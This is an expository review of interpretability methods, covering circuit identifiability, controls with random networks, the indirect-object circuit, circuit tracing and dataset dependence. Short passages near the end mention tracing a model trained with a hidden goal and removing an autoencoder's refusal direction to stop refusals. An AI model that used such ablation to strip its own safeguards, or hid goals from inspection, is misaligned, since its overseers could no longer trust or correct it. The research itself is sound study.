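Even if researchers agreed on one ablation and found a circuit with a perfect score, they would still need to know whether another circuit could do equally well. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the evidence and meets the stated criteria.

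*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates the problem with a network of two nodes, A and B, that each copy the input, which is 0 or 1. The output is 1 if either node is 1. If a researcher tests a circuit by setting everything outside it to zero, then A alone, B alone, and A and B together all reproduce the network's output perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit makes the problem worse, because it rules out A and B together, which is the only complete answer, and leaves a tie between A alone and B alone.

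A different intervention settles the question. The researcher sets the input to 0 and forces one node to 1.

| Explanation | Predicted output with A forced to 1 | Predicted output with B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 | 0 |
| B alone | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| What the network does | 1 | 1 |

Adding tests can only reduce the number of explanations that fit perfectly. The tests to add are obvious in this network, but finding them is an unsolved problem in a large model, where one pathway may take over from another only on certain prompts.

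Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied how many explanations survive the field's own criteria. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively or nearly so. Their main example computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, P and Q, is 1. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each. There are several ways to compute XOR from simpler logical steps, and two of them are:

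1. Check that at least one input is 1, check that they are not both 1, and require both conditions.
2. Check for P without Q, check for Q without P, and accept either.

| P, Q | At least one | Not both | P without Q | Q without P | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The methods produce the same outputs but different intermediate values, so one might expect to learn which method the network uses by looking inside it.

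Méloux and colleagues tried both of the field's usual strategies on a tiny network. One is to find a circuit and then interpret its parts. This produced 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had about 536 interpretations in which every neuron acted as a logic gate consistent with its activations, for a total of 45,543 explanations of the same network.

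Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for neurons that carry its intermediate values. The standard check is an interchange intervention. The researcher changes an intermediate value in the algorithm to what it would have been on another input, makes the corresponding change to the neurons, and compares the algorithm's output with the network's. Méloux and colleagues tried this with the two algorithms above and found 159 ways to match them to neurons with perfect agreement. These included matches for both algorithms, so even intervening on internal states could not distinguish between them.

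As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to about 3,700 with the second. These medians exclude networks for which the search found no explanation. None of the networks that Méloux and colleagues trained had exactly one interpretation of a circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match to an algorithm.

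The totals probably exaggerate how much the explanations differ. For example, a circuit with one superfluous connection counts separately from the same circuit without it. But Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the simplest or sparsest explanation still left more than one, so near-duplicates can't account for the whole problem.

The implications for language models are less clear. An XOR network performs one task and has only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise, so its behaviour puts few constraints on an explanation. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer valid explanations, at least up to four gates. Language models have far more parts than these networks, which should increase the number of explanations. They also perform far more tasks, which should reduce it. Experiments on toy networks can't establish which effect is stronger. Méloux and colleagues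 also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, but those layers had only three neurons each.

### Does it matter if several explanations fit?

One reply is that researchers shouldn't have expected a single explanation. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) question the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. They want researchers to choose a level of description that suits the question, as biologists do when they study cells, organs or whole animals.

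This answer works well for disagreements between levels, but not for the XOR network. Méloux and colleagues anticipated it by fixing both the behaviour to explain and the kind of explanation they would accept, so their competing explanations are all at the same level.

A realist can reply that one of the competing explanations is still correct. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network's own computations contain a unique ideal explanation of its behaviour, which researchers are trying to extract. They may be right, but knowing that such an explanation exists is of little use to a researcher whose evidence fits thousands of alternatives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this point without rejecting realism, arguing that a researcher who wants the true algorithm has an even greater need for evidence that singles it out.

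The ambiguity matters in practice only when the surviving explanations predict different effects from a planned change to the model. In the network with two copying nodes, for example, someone who believed that A alone produced the output would expect removing A to stop it, but B would still produce it.

### Networks with nothing to find

Another way to check a method is to apply it where there is nothing to discover. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran an analysis that was standard at the time. The analysis picked out places in the salmon's brain whose signals matched the emotional content of the photographs. It tested so many places that some matched by chance, and it did not correct for this.

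Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders. They made copies of Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) with random weights, though some copies kept the trained embeddings, and trained autoencoders on the activations of every version. A language model described what activated each dictionary entry, and a judge used the description to decide whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activated the entry.

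In the largest model, entries from the trained and random versions scored about equally well. The judge did little better than guessing only in another control, which gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smaller models. Heap and colleagues also mention earlier studies of a one-layer language model and of models trained on chess, in which trained and random versions were easier to tell apart.

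A random network has learned nothing, but it still receives real text, and as long as each word always has the same embedding, the network's activations depend on which words are present. An autoencoder can therefore find entries that respond to a particular word, and an accurate description of such an entry should score well. The experiment weakens high scores as evidence that an autoencoder has found something the model learned. It doesn't show that the descriptions are wrong, or that the entries from trained models are meaningless.

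Heap and colleagues also found a measure that did distinguish the trained models from the random ones. Entries in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, while most entries in the random models responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth. The 95% score that Tigges and colleagues reported for their descriptions of neurons would be more informative alongside the equivalent score for a randomised copy of their model.

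*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this comparison into a statistical test. A researcher applies a method to the trained model and to several randomised copies, then computes

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The paper tries the test on probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property of the text from a model's activations.

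- Sentiment in film reviews: probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, did much better than guessing. None did significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of BERT.
- Parts of speech: only the middle layers of BERT beat the random versions.
- Locations of places: here the random versions of a small Pythia model kept their trained embeddings, which already contained a good deal of geography. Random layers blurred this information, while the trained layers slightly sharpened it. By the last layers, the trained model was clearly ahead.

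Despite the sentiment result, BERT may have learned something about sentiment. Words like "awful" are strong clues on their own, and a probe can pick them up from any network that keeps words distinct. Comparing a probe with a random network helps to separate what the model has computed from what was already in its input, which comparing it with guessing doesn't do. The result on places shows that this control can also support a positive claim.

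Methods that use interventions need such controls too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2025 proof by Sutter and colleagues that methods for matching algorithms to networks can in general produce explanations for random networks. Passing a comparison with random networks is still only weak evidence that an explanation is right. Both XOR algorithms above fitted a network that had really learned XOR, so a comparison with random networks could not help researchers choose between them.

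### Systems whose workings are known

A system that people already understand provides a harder test, because they can check whether the method's answer is right. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in several early home computers. The simulated chip ran three video games, including Donkey Kong and Space Invaders. In one experiment, they disabled the transistors one at a time and checked which games would still start.

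Some transistors happened to be necessary for only one game, but each does a simple job that many programs could use. An experimenter who knew nothing about computers might have called the ones that Donkey Kong needed "Donkey Kong transistors", as if they were specific to that game. Jonas and Kording concluded that their analyses found real structure in the data without revealing how the chip processes information.

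The study gives strong reason not to name a part after the behaviour that stops when someone removes it, but it is weaker evidence against interpretability as a whole. Jonas and Kording tested methods from neuroscience on a designed chip, which may have little in common with a trained network. Besides removing parts, interpretability researchers can also copy in activations from other prompts or read the weights. They can still make the same mistake, because an attention head that matters for choosing a name might do something quite general that this task happens to need.

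Compiled transformers are closer to the systems that the field studies. The two that Shi and colleagues tested passed every test, so it is possible to pass them. But a compiler gives each part of the network a clearly defined job, which training may not do. A method that works on a compiled network may therefore still work poorly on an ordinary model, though failure on a compiled network is a serious problem.

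### Do researchers state what they assume?

These problems would matter less if each paper explained what its scores depend on. Lin and Liu audited ten papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. Five papers treated a good test score as if it were evidence for those assumptions, three did so in part, and two, which had set out to criticise existing methods, kept the scores and the assumptions separate. No paper included a test that could have shown a core assumption to be false, though three partly examined how their conclusions might change.

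One person coded these ten papers, so nobody measured how far a second reader would have agreed. Two people worked independently on the larger set of thirty, mostly from abstracts.

| Question | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of claim does the abstract make? | 80% | 0.56 |
| Does the paper disclose its assumptions? | 57% | 0.26 |
| Does it test whether they could be false? | 77% | 0.52 |
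| Does it use a score in place of an assumption? | 77% | 0.43 |

Lin and Liu counted either 19 or 26 papers that used a score in place of an assumption, depending on how they resolved the disagreements. When another person coded the same records, agreement on disclosure fell almost to chance, with a kappa of 0.08. A kappa of 0 is the level of agreement expected from guessing, and 1 is perfect agreement.

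Lin and Liu argue that the low agreement on disclosure strengthens their case, because readers would easily recognise a clear statement of assumptions. That may be part of the reason, but an unclear coding scheme or asking people to judge a whole paper from its abstract would produce the same disagreement. Since Lin and Liu also picked the ten papers by hand, the individual cases are the most useful evidence in the audit, because other readers can check them against the papers.

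A separate pilot study by Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence for them. In roughly half, the wording could suggest a stronger conclusion than the method supported. For example, a paper might say that a layer "encodes" a concept when the experiment showed only that a probe could predict the concept from that layer. Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings, and acknowledge that such verbs may just be habits of the field.

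### What would make the tests more informative?

Lin and Liu propose that papers state whether they make a causal claim, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would change if an assumption failed. If the indirect-object circuit had come with such a list, reviewers could have asked about dormant pathways before Makelov and colleagues raised the problem. This would take little work, but Lin and Liu recognise that it could turn into boilerplate. The list would also omit any assumptions the researchers hadn't noticed.

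Joshi and colleagues propose matching each claim to one of three kinds of evidence. For the claim that certain activations control whether a model refuses harmful requests, associational evidence shows that the activations predict refusal. Interventional evidence shows that changing the activations changes how often the model refuses on the tested prompts. Counterfactual evidence concerns a single case, such as whether a particular change would have made the model refuse a request that it accepted. They argue that evidence of one kind does not support a claim of the next kind in this order.

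The distinction between predicting and controlling is valuable, and researchers could adopt it immediately. The distinction between interventions and counterfactuals is less of an obstacle for networks than for medicine, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed, while a doctor can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. It is still hard to decide what to hold fixed in the second run and to rule out other mechanisms that would have produced the same result.

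Hu and colleagues add a requirement that bears more directly on those rival mechanisms. They want researchers to treat the unit of analysis as a hypothesis, and also to state what operation a part performs and use it to predict where and when an intervention will have an effect, which later quantities will change, and which will stay the same. Researchers who claim just that a head matters for names can predict only that ablating it will hurt performance. If they claim that it copies the name that appears once, they can also predict what should happen when the names change places.

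If several explanations pass the tests, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them instead of picking one. A list of 45,543 explanations would be useless, but a researcher could report what they have in common. Hu and colleagues similarly suggest looking for whatever stays the same across training runs and models, since different parts may carry out the same algorithm. *The Dead Salmons* exempts exploratory work from its framework, which seems wise because researchers need some freedom to look around before they know what to test.

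Philosophy can help researchers word their claims, for example by keeping the different meanings of "feature" apart. Clearer concepts don't supply the missing evidence, but Williams and colleagues also recommend looking for it in unusual inputs and patterns of failure, because different algorithms tend to break in different ways.

A model's mistakes can help identify its mechanism, as when the pizza networks struggled to add nearly opposite numbers, or when Gao and colleagues predicted mistakes on long lists from a circuit's use of averaging. This evidence requires no ablation, so it doesn't depend on how a researcher chooses to ablate. It can separate two mechanisms that behave alike on ordinary prompts if they make different mistakes. Only an experiment inside the network can distinguish mechanisms that also fail in the same way.

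## Which behaviours get studied, and why those?

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* describes the usual procedure for explaining a model behaviour. Researchers pick a set of prompts that bring out the behaviour and a metric for it, then use activation patching to find the parts of the model involved. Each step suits some behaviours much better than others, so the tools narrow the choice of behaviour before anyone runs an experiment.

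### What a behaviour needs

Suppose a researcher wants to know why a chat model praises weak business plans. Activation patching requires a second prompt on which the model behaves differently, and the two prompts should differ in one controlled way. Otherwise each patch carries over many differences, and the researcher can't tell which of them mattered. A weak plan and a strong one would differ in hundreds of words, but the researcher could use the same plan twice, introduced first as "my plan" and then as "a plan". These prompts also line up token by token, so the researcher can easily copy an activation from one prompt to the same position in the other.

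The model's reply may run to several paragraphs, with praise throughout. The usual measure compares the scores of two possible next tokens, so the researcher might end both prompts with "Overall, this plan is" and compare "good" with "bad". The study then covers only how one word about ownership affects one word of judgement, and the rest of flattery may or may not work the same way.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) shows how strict these requirements can be. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark is a standard set of tasks, prompts and scores for comparing methods. Its subtraction problems all have positive results, so that the answer is a single token where possible. Its arithmetic circuit tests leave out two models, Gemma-2 2B and Qwen-2.5 0.5B, because they write each digit as a separate token. Gemma was excluded for this format even though it answered 65% of the additions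 correctly and so had some way of adding.

The model also has to be good at the task. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, advise newcomers to choose behaviours with high accuracy, because low accuracy suggests that the model has no reliable mechanism to find. In one half of the benchmark, Mueller and colleagues discard every example that the model gets wrong on either the original prompt or the altered versions. Gemma correctly answered 79% of a set of easy school science questions, but only 55% after the experimenters moved the right answer and changed the letters of the options, so the rule must remove at least 45% of these questions.

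Discarding mistakes makes sense for someone who wants to know how a model succeeds. But mistakes can help researchers distinguish mechanisms that look alike on ordinary prompts, as they did for the clock and pizza networks. People who worry about safety also often care most about failures. Mueller and colleagues suggest studying failures as a possible extension.

Localisation enters through the score for circuits. The benchmark builds circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and measures how closely each reproduces the model's preference between two answers. If f(k) is the fraction of that preference recovered by a circuit with a share k of the connections, the distance from the full model is

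distance = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, for k from 0 to 1

A distance of 0 is best. If 0.1% of the connections are enough to reproduce the behaviour, a good method can get very close to 0. If every connection contributes equally, f(k) = k and the distance is 0.5 whichever connections the method picks. Such a behaviour is useless as a benchmark task because all methods get the same score. It is also unattractive as a research project because the circuit would be too large to describe.

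Researchers who want legible results tend to choose tasks for which someone can write down the algorithm in advance. Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, asked the public to suggest behaviours of GPT-2 Small for its interpretability team to explain. It wanted tasks that are common in the training text and that the model performs by a simple rule, and its "gold standard" was a rule that someone could write as a short program.

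The other half of the benchmark has a similar requirement, because it starts from a proposed algorithm and looks for activations that encode one of its variables. For two-digit addition, Mueller and colleagues proposed the method children learn, with a variable for whether to carry a one. In Llama-3.1 8B, the best candidate for this variable matched the algorithm's predictions in 65% of tests, compared with 45% when they swapped the whole activation. In Gemma, the results were no better than chance. For multiple-choice questions, the best candidates for the position of the right answer matched in 84–100% of tests.

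Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that these models may not have a carry variable at all, or may store it in a form their methods can't find. The first possibility would fit what Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which seems to add by combining a rough estimate with an exact last digit. A researcher who looks only for algorithms people already know could record the absence of a carry variable as a failed search and move on to an easier task.

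The computation a method requires also affects which behaviours get studied. Exact patching requires a separate run of the model for each connection, and Mueller and colleagues had enough computing power to do this only for their two smallest models, with 117 million and 0.5 billion parameters. When they tried another method on larger models, it ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte processor. Approximations of exact patching that require less computation did at least as well on most tasks, so computation is becoming less of an obstacle. But researchers outside the leading companies can't see the activations of closed models, however much computing power they have.

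### The model case: two names in a sentence

The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small meets all these requirements. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". They chose the task partly because it "admits an interpretable algorithm", which is to find the names, discard any that appears twice, and output the remaining one.

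"Interpretability in the Wild" built its prompts from 15 sentence templates, filled with random places, objects and single-token names. Each prompt had a partner with three different names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". The partner has the same grammar but no single right answer. Patching in an activation from the partner therefore removes the information about which name is repeated, but keeps the information that the sentence is about people and that a name should come next.

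The measure was the right name's score minus the other name's, which averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts. A gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the other. The model gave the right name the higher score 99.3% of the time.

Wang and colleagues then worked backwards from the output, looking first for heads that directly affected the gap, then for heads that affected those heads, and so on. They ended up with 26 heads in seven groups, which carry out three main steps.

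1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has appeared before and record mostly where it appeared.
2. At the end of the sentence, other heads read this record and turn the attention of later heads away from "John".
3. The later heads, called name movers, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

Some of the 26 heads make the right answer less likely, and others are backups. When the team ablated all the name movers at once, the gap fell by only 5% because the backups started copying the name instead.

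Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. Since the circuit relies on finding the repeated name, a second mention of "Mary" should disrupt it. When they inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred "John" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so adding a sentence wasn't enough to cause the mistake. They admit that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit, but knowing it helped them decide where to look.

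Each choice that made the study possible also left something out.

| Choice | What it made possible | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Fifteen templates and single-token names | Comparing the same position across prompts | Longer names and most other ways to phrase the sentence |
| Partner prompts with three different names | Isolating how the model chooses between the names | How the model knows that a name should come next |
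| A score that compares two names | One clear number for each prompt | The other words the model might say, which had about half the probability |
| Attention heads as the only parts | A circuit small enough to draw | The work of the MLPs |
| GPT-2 Small | A thorough search | Whether larger models do the same |

The missing MLPs matter more than ablating them one at a time suggests. The model still did well when the team ablated any one MLP after the first, but it couldn't do the task at all when they ablated all of those MLPs together. Wang and colleagues left this for later work. The larger GPT-2 Medium also had a small set of heads that directly affected the answer, but not all of them attended to the two names, so its mechanism may be more complicated.

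Even within these limits, the account left a good deal unexplained, although the model was small and the task was one of the easiest natural ones anyone could find. The team searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and found differences of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original gap.

### A family of similar tasks

Most of the best-known circuit studies use similar tasks. The first seven tasks in the table below come from Rai and colleagues' list of published circuits, which they note is incomplete. Mueller and colleagues use the last three, along with indirect objects and arithmetic. Prompt lengths are for a typical example. The last column shows whether a person could have written a short rule for the right answer before the study began.

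| Task | Prompt | Answer | Models | Short rule known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue a repeated sequence | 8 words | Part of a name | Two-layer toy model, GPT-2 Small | Yes |
| Indirect object | 13 words | A name | GPT-2 Small; up to 8 billion parameters in the benchmark | Yes |
| Next variable in Python documentation | A few lines of code | A variable name | Four-layer toy model | Yes |
| Complete a range of years | 11 words | Two digits | GPT-2 Small | Yes |
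| Pronoun for a profession | 4 words | A pronoun | GPT-2 Small | No, the model follows a stereotype |
| Agreement between subject and verb | 5 words | A verb | Pythia, 70 million parameters | Yes |
| Arithmetic | 8 words | A number | Llama, 8 billion | Yes |
| Multiple choice about an object's colour | 19 words | A letter | 0.5 to 8 billion | Yes |
| Multiple choice about school science | 24 words | A letter | 2 and 8 billion | Only for turning the answer into a letter |
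| Facts about cities | 6 words | A place or language | 2 and 8 billion | No, the model has to recall a fact |

Each of the ten tasks has a word, a number or a letter as its answer, and seven have a short rule. None involves long reasoning or work as an agent. Even when researchers know the rule for a task, they may find that the model does it another way. For subtraction, Nikankin and colleagues found thousands of rough heuristics in Llama 3 8B instead of the method taught in school.

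Studying larger models doesn't by itself remove the restrictions. Rai and colleagues describe a study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, that also used multiple-choice questions. Han and colleagues included some even larger models but still relied on pairs of nearly identical prompts.

Rai and colleagues report that critics call this pattern "streetlight interpretability", after the man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because he can see better there. The team that found the indirect-object circuit has used the phrase about its own work.

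The benchmark offers some evidence about behaviours just beyond those researchers usually study. Its designers chose indirect objects and arithmetic because many researchers had studied them, and multiple-choice questions because few had. The next table gives the smallest distance from the full model that any method achieved, where 0 is best and random circuits scored about 0.7.

| Task | Already well studied? | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
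|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Yes | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic | Yes | – | 0.00 |
| Multiple choice about colours | No | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Easy science questions | No | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Hard science questions | No | – | 0.18 |

In Llama, small circuits reproduced the well-studied tasks almost perfectly and the science questions noticeably less well. One would expect this if researchers had started with unusually compact behaviours. But the difference in Gemma is slight, and five tasks are too few to establish a trend. The methods may also suit the indirect-object task better because their inventors developed them on it. Even the result of 0.18 is far better than random, so the methods still work to some extent on less familiar tasks.

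Standard tasks can also reinforce the original choice. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery* tested whether its algorithms could recover circuits that people had already found by hand. A method that passes this test is good at finding circuits like those. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition in which some teams substantially improved on the benchmark's original scores. Mueller and colleagues had warned that repeated work on the same tasks can produce methods that improve only on a narrow range of prompts. They included two unfamiliar tasks for this reason, but those tasks also become familiar once teams compete on them.

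### A broader method and its success rate

Circuit tracing, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, removes two of the requirements for studying a behaviour. Researchers no longer need a partner prompt or a guess at the algorithm in advance. As *Circuit Tracing* explains, they build a replacement model in which more interpretable features replace the MLPs. They then choose an output token and trace back which features contributed to it, which features contributed to those, and so on. The result is a graph for one token on one prompt.

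For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku led from features for Dallas to features for Texas and then to "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also traced refusals, invented answers and the behaviour of a model trained to have a hidden goal, none of which has a textbook algorithm.

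Some results surprised the researchers. They expected the model to improvise the end of a rhyming line, but features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the line began. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature made the model end the line with "habit". Studies that start with a known algorithm rarely allow such a discovery.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say their published examples, which they call success cases, are "undoubtedly a biased sample". The estimate is rough, because they don't define satisfying insight or say how they chose the prompts, and it applies to only one model. It is still valuable because few interpretability papers report any success rate.

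A satisfying graph also leaves out a lot of the computation.

- **Attention patterns.** The method takes from the original model how much each head attends to each token and treats this as fixed. It can trace what a head moved but not why the head looked there.
- **Errors.** The replacement features don't fully reproduce the original activations. Error terms make up the difference, and nobody can interpret them.
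- **Small contributions.** The researchers remove features and connections that have little effect on the output, then group the remaining features by hand.

The missing attention patterns would be a serious problem for the indirect-object task. Half of the circuit's 26 heads make the name movers attend to "Mary" instead of "John". Circuit tracing would take that attention as given and show that the name movers copied "Mary". The method and the older circuit studies therefore have almost opposite omissions, since Wang and colleagues explained the attention and left out the MLPs.

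Lindsey and colleagues say that even their successes capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the model may not have planned, or the replacement model may have lacked the right features. The same uncertainty limits the method's use for safety. They write that failing to find a problem would be only modest evidence that a model is safe, because there is a good chance they would have missed it.

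Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have since replicated and extended the method, according to Neuronpedia, a platform for exploring model features. If they reported how many prompts they tried and how many they could explain, others could check whether explaining a quarter of them is typical.

### How success rates distort the picture

Success rates matter because people learn about neural networks mostly from the behaviours that researchers managed to explain. Suppose that 40 out of 100 behaviours are compact, meaning that a small set of parts controls each one. Suppose also that researchers try to explain all 100 but publish only their successes.

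| | Behaviours | Success rate | Published circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact | 40 | 80% | 32 |
| Not compact | 60 | 10% | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 38% | 38 |

Of the 38 published circuits, 32 (84%) are compact. Even if every paper is correct, someone who read them all would conclude that most behaviours are compact, when most are not.

Researchers also choose which behaviours to study. If they attempted half of the compact behaviours and a tenth of the others, they could expect to publish about 27 compact circuits for every one of the other kind, so compact circuits would make up 96% of the total.

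The published circuits alone can't reveal how strong this effect is. These three imaginary situations, again with invented numbers, produce the same mix of papers:

| Behaviours that are compact | Success on compact ones | Success on the rest | Published per 100 attempts | Published circuits that are compact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 50% | 50% | 50 | 84% |
| 40% | 80% | 10% | 38 | 84% |
| 10% | 80% | 1.7% | About 10 | 84% |

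The situations differ in how often researchers fail, so a record of failures would help tell them apart. An estimated quarter of prompts gave a satisfying account. If 84% of those accounts were compact, then out of every 100 prompts, 21 had a compact explanation, 4 had one that wasn't compact, and 75 remain unexplained. The true share of compact cases could then be anywhere from 21% to 96%, which is a wide range, but we couldn't calculate it without counting the failures.

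The calculation weakens one common argument for the localisation assumption, that researchers keep finding small circuits. They would keep finding them even if small circuits were fairly rare, as long as they mostly looked for small circuits and dropped the projects that didn't produce one. None of this shows that most behaviours are diffuse, and researchers have also published messy results. Lindsey and colleagues report that their most consistent finding was the model's massive complexity, even in simple cases.

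### When simple cases support general claims

Most sciences begin with simple cases. Wang and colleagues compare their task to a model organism, such as the fruit fly, which biologists study closely because it is convenient and much of what they learn applies to other species. They argue that studying a clearly defined task in one model lets researchers describe in detail things that probably occur more widely.

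A study of how a model chooses between two names found attention heads that compensate for others and heads that push against the right answer. This narrow task gave researchers something specific to look for elsewhere, without requiring them to assume that all behaviours resemble it. Later researchers found the same kinds of compensation in other models and on ordinary text.

Biologists have reasons to expect that a result in flies will carry over to people, because the two share ancestors and biologists can check whether they share a particular gene. Interpretability researchers need similar reasons, and the evidence so far is mixed. As supporting evidence, Rai and colleagues report that *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found some of the same attention heads used in the indirect-object task and in a task about coloured objects. They also describe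 a study in which the specialised heads for indirect objects and ranges of years appeared in models of different sizes after similar amounts of training.

In a comparison of GPT-2 models trained from different random starting points, however, only 1–5% of neurons had counterparts in the other models. Results about attention heads may therefore be more likely to carry over than results about single neurons. Shared parts are also weaker evidence that a result carries over than a shared mechanism is, because the same part can do different jobs in different tasks. An induction head can help with many tasks, but in the indirect-object circuit it supplies the position of a name, which isn't the job researchers first discovered it doing.

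A researcher who wants to extend a result could use it to make a prediction about a harder case before examining that case. For example, someone who thinks name movers matter in long stories could predict which heads will affect the model's prediction of a character's name several pages after its last mention, and what kind of extra sentence will cause the model to make a mistake. If the predictions fail, the circuit is still correct for short sentences but explains little about how the model handles stories.

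Claims about networks in general, such as that most behaviours are compact, need a sample that wasn't chosen for convenience. Researchers could draw prompts at random from ordinary use, decide in advance what would count as an explanation, and report every failure. Lindsey and colleagues say the overall picture in a graph usually becomes clear within one or two hours when the method works, although checking it can take longer. At that rate, a first look at 100 random prompts would take one person about three to five weeks.

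## How far do findings depend on the prompts and data used?

Researchers observe part of a network on a chosen set of texts, and then usually describe what that part does in general. This assumes that the part plays the same role on other texts. When other researchers tested this assumption by changing the texts, some findings held up well and others changed completely.

### A neuron with three meanings

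What a neuron appears to represent can depend on the dataset used to study it. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) gave an early example from BERT, a 2018 language model. The researchers collected about 625,000 sentences from four sources and looked at the ten from each source that most strongly activated a given neuron. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top questions from the website Quora asked about the meaning of a song. The top sentences from one set of Wikipedia passages began with a date and described an event, and those from novels were about someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

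Other neurons behaved similarly, averaging 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four sources. Two annotators read each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was a random sample. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 14% of the sets of randomly sampled sentences, so they were not just imagining the patterns within each source. But both also found a pattern in 82% of the sets for random directions in activation space.

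Bolukbasi and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so sentences on one subject form a cluster. The four sources also occupy mostly separate regions, and a simple classifier could identify a sentence's source from its activations alone. On a map where distance east represents one neuron's activation, Quora might lie in the north and Wikipedia in the south. The easternmost Quora sentences lie close together, so they tend to share a subject. The easternmost Wikipedia sentences tend to share a different subject because they are in another part of the map. The two groups may have nothing in common except that they activate the neuron strongly.

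Some directions kept a meaning across sources. The team sorted sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within a single source, it did for 23–30% of the pairs of neurons and words. The pattern held in all four sources for only 1.9% of pairs, though that is far more than chance would produce.

The study is now mainly of historical interest as evidence about neurons. Its "neurons" were coordinates of BERT's final output for a token that represents the whole sentence. They are closer to coordinates of the residual stream than to the MLP neurons of recent work, which may be why they looked no more meaningful than random directions. Shone and Dunlap still list the study as one reason researchers moved away from neurons. The study's advice to check a label on several kinds of text applies to any unit of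 analysis.

### What a dictionary learns from its training text

The choice of text affects which entries a sparse autoencoder learns as well as how researchers label them. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* compares two autoencoders trained on the same layer of a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, one using web text and the other using conversations with chatbots. Each had 32,768 entries and was trained on 400 million tokens.

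The test was whether each dictionary captured the model's refusal direction, which is the average activation at the end of harmful requests minus the average at the end of harmless ones. It took more than 32 entries from the web-text dictionary to approximate this direction better than one entry from the chat dictionary did. The most important chat entry was active at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The most important web-text entry was often active at the end of the assistant's replies, and the next was active on line breaks, often in text about chemistry.

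The difference also mattered for controlling the model. Removing the direction of one entry in the chat autoencoder from the model's activations prevented refusals slightly better than removing the refusal direction itself. The best entry in the web-text autoencoder worked less well. This gap would have been hard to predict from the standard scores, because the web-text autoencoder explained 75% of the variance on chat text and the chat autoencoder explained 81%.

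A dictionary of limited size favours concepts that are common in its training text. Suppose it has room for one more entry. In this invented example, an entry for refusal would reduce the squared error by 10 each time it was active, and an entry for recipes would reduce it by 2. The recipe entry would still reduce the total error more if it was active more than five times as often.

| Possible entry | Active per million tokens of web text | Error saved | Active per million tokens of chat | Error saved |
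|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Recipes | 100 | 200 | 100 | 200 |

A dictionary trained on a model's activations from web text would favour features for recipes, while one trained on the same model's activations from chat would favour features for refusal. A larger dictionary might have room for both.

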